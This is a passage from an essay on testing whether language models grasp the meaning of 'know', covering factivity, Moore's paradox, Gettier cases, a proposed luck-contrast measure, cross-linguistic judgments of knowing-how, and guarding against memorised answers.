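The sentence "The side gate is closed, but I don't know that it is" is worth testing because it could show whether models treat assertion as requiring knowledge or only belief. But it would not test factivity directly either. Adding "but I don't believe that it is" also makes the assertion odd, even though belief is not factive. So if a model rated the "know" sentence as odd, that would not show that it treats knowledge as requiring truth.

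In a better test, the model would judge Robin's remarks as assertions and also suppose that they are true. A model that understood both the paradox and the factivity of "know" would reject "The gate is closed, but I don't believe that it is" only as an assertion, but would reject "I know that the gate is closed, but it is open" as a supposition too.

### True beliefs that are only lucky

A model could get a perfect score on every test of factivity and still take "know" to mean "believe truly". This reading satisfies the truth axiom, because

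(Bp ∧ p) → p

Tests that compare knowledge with false belief therefore cannot expose the mistake.

Lucky guesses would expose a model that takes knowledge to be just true belief, but not one that makes the subtler mistake of taking it to be true belief held for good reasons. Gettier cases count against that second definition. In the robot dog example, James has good reasons for his true belief that there is a dog in the field, but he still doesn't know it. The table shows how a test with several versions of the story could separate these readings. The question in each row is whether James knows that there is a dog in the field.

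| What happens | "Know" as true belief | "Know" as true belief with good reasons | Usual view of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| James sees a real dog. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| James sees a robot dog, and there is no real one. | No | No | No |
| James guesses that there is a dog, and there is one. | Yes | No | No |
| James sees a robot dog, and a real one is hiding nearby. | Yes | Yes | No |

The first two rows are a test of factivity, and all three readings pass it. The last row separates the usual view from both of the others. A tester could measure how far a model takes luck into account by comparing the first row with the last:

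luck contrast = Pr("yes" | real dog seen) − Pr("yes" | real dog hidden)

A model that takes "know" to mean "believe truly" would score zero. The same stories could end with "James ___ that there is a dog in the field", and the tester could compare the probabilities the model assigns to "knows" and "thinks" without asking a question.

No published study seems to give Gettier cases to language models, though several come close. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, apply philosophers' definitions of knowledge to language models, but they ask whether the models themselves know things. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) compares models to people in Gettier cases when the models act correctly but give wrong explanations. That too concerns the model's own success, not its understanding of the word "know". *OmniToM* (2026) has models label the beliefs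 of characters in stories as true or false, and by source, such as perception, testimony or inference. It has no label for luck, so James's belief about the dog could get the same labels whether he had seen a real dog or a robot.

The closest experiment concerns knowing how to do something. In *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI*, Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave chatbots stories from philosophy in English and Japanese. In one story, someone who has never skied learns about it from textbooks and videos. In another, someone becomes able to sing well by artificial means, without practice. Earlier research had found that people's judgments depend heavily on their language.

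| Does the person know how to do it? | English speakers who say yes | Japanese speakers who say yes |
|---|---|---|
| Ski, after only reading and watching | 19% | 68% |
| Sing well, without any practice | 79% | 17% |

The chatbots gave different answers from one another, and each was inconsistent in its own answers. But the correct answers are not obvious, since an answer that matches English usage may be wrong in Japanese. An answer key for questions about knowledge therefore needs human answers in the same language as the test.

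Gettier cases may be safer in this respect. Machery, Stich and colleagues found cases of justified true belief that people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States did not judge to be knowledge. But people's answers vary from story to story, so a test should use stories for which human answers already exist. The story in which Maxi's sister takes out his chocolate and puts it back would be a poor choice because philosophers may disagree about whether he still knows where it is.

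Testers would also have to guard against remembered answers. In Gettier's example, which *Two Types of Refutation in Philosophical Argumentation* retells, Smith believes that Jones will get a job and has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. This is true, but only because Smith himself will get the job and happens to have ten coins too. A model that has read about this case can recite the verdict that Smith doesn't know this, much as Haiku recited Moore's rule. New stories would make reciting harder, and testers could count how often a model mentions Gettier in its reasoning.

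Tests that use stories should also vary the order of the questions. *Philosophical Significance of Artificial Intuitions* reports that a language model understood stories about free will better than human participants did, but that its judgments depended heavily on the framing and order of the questions.
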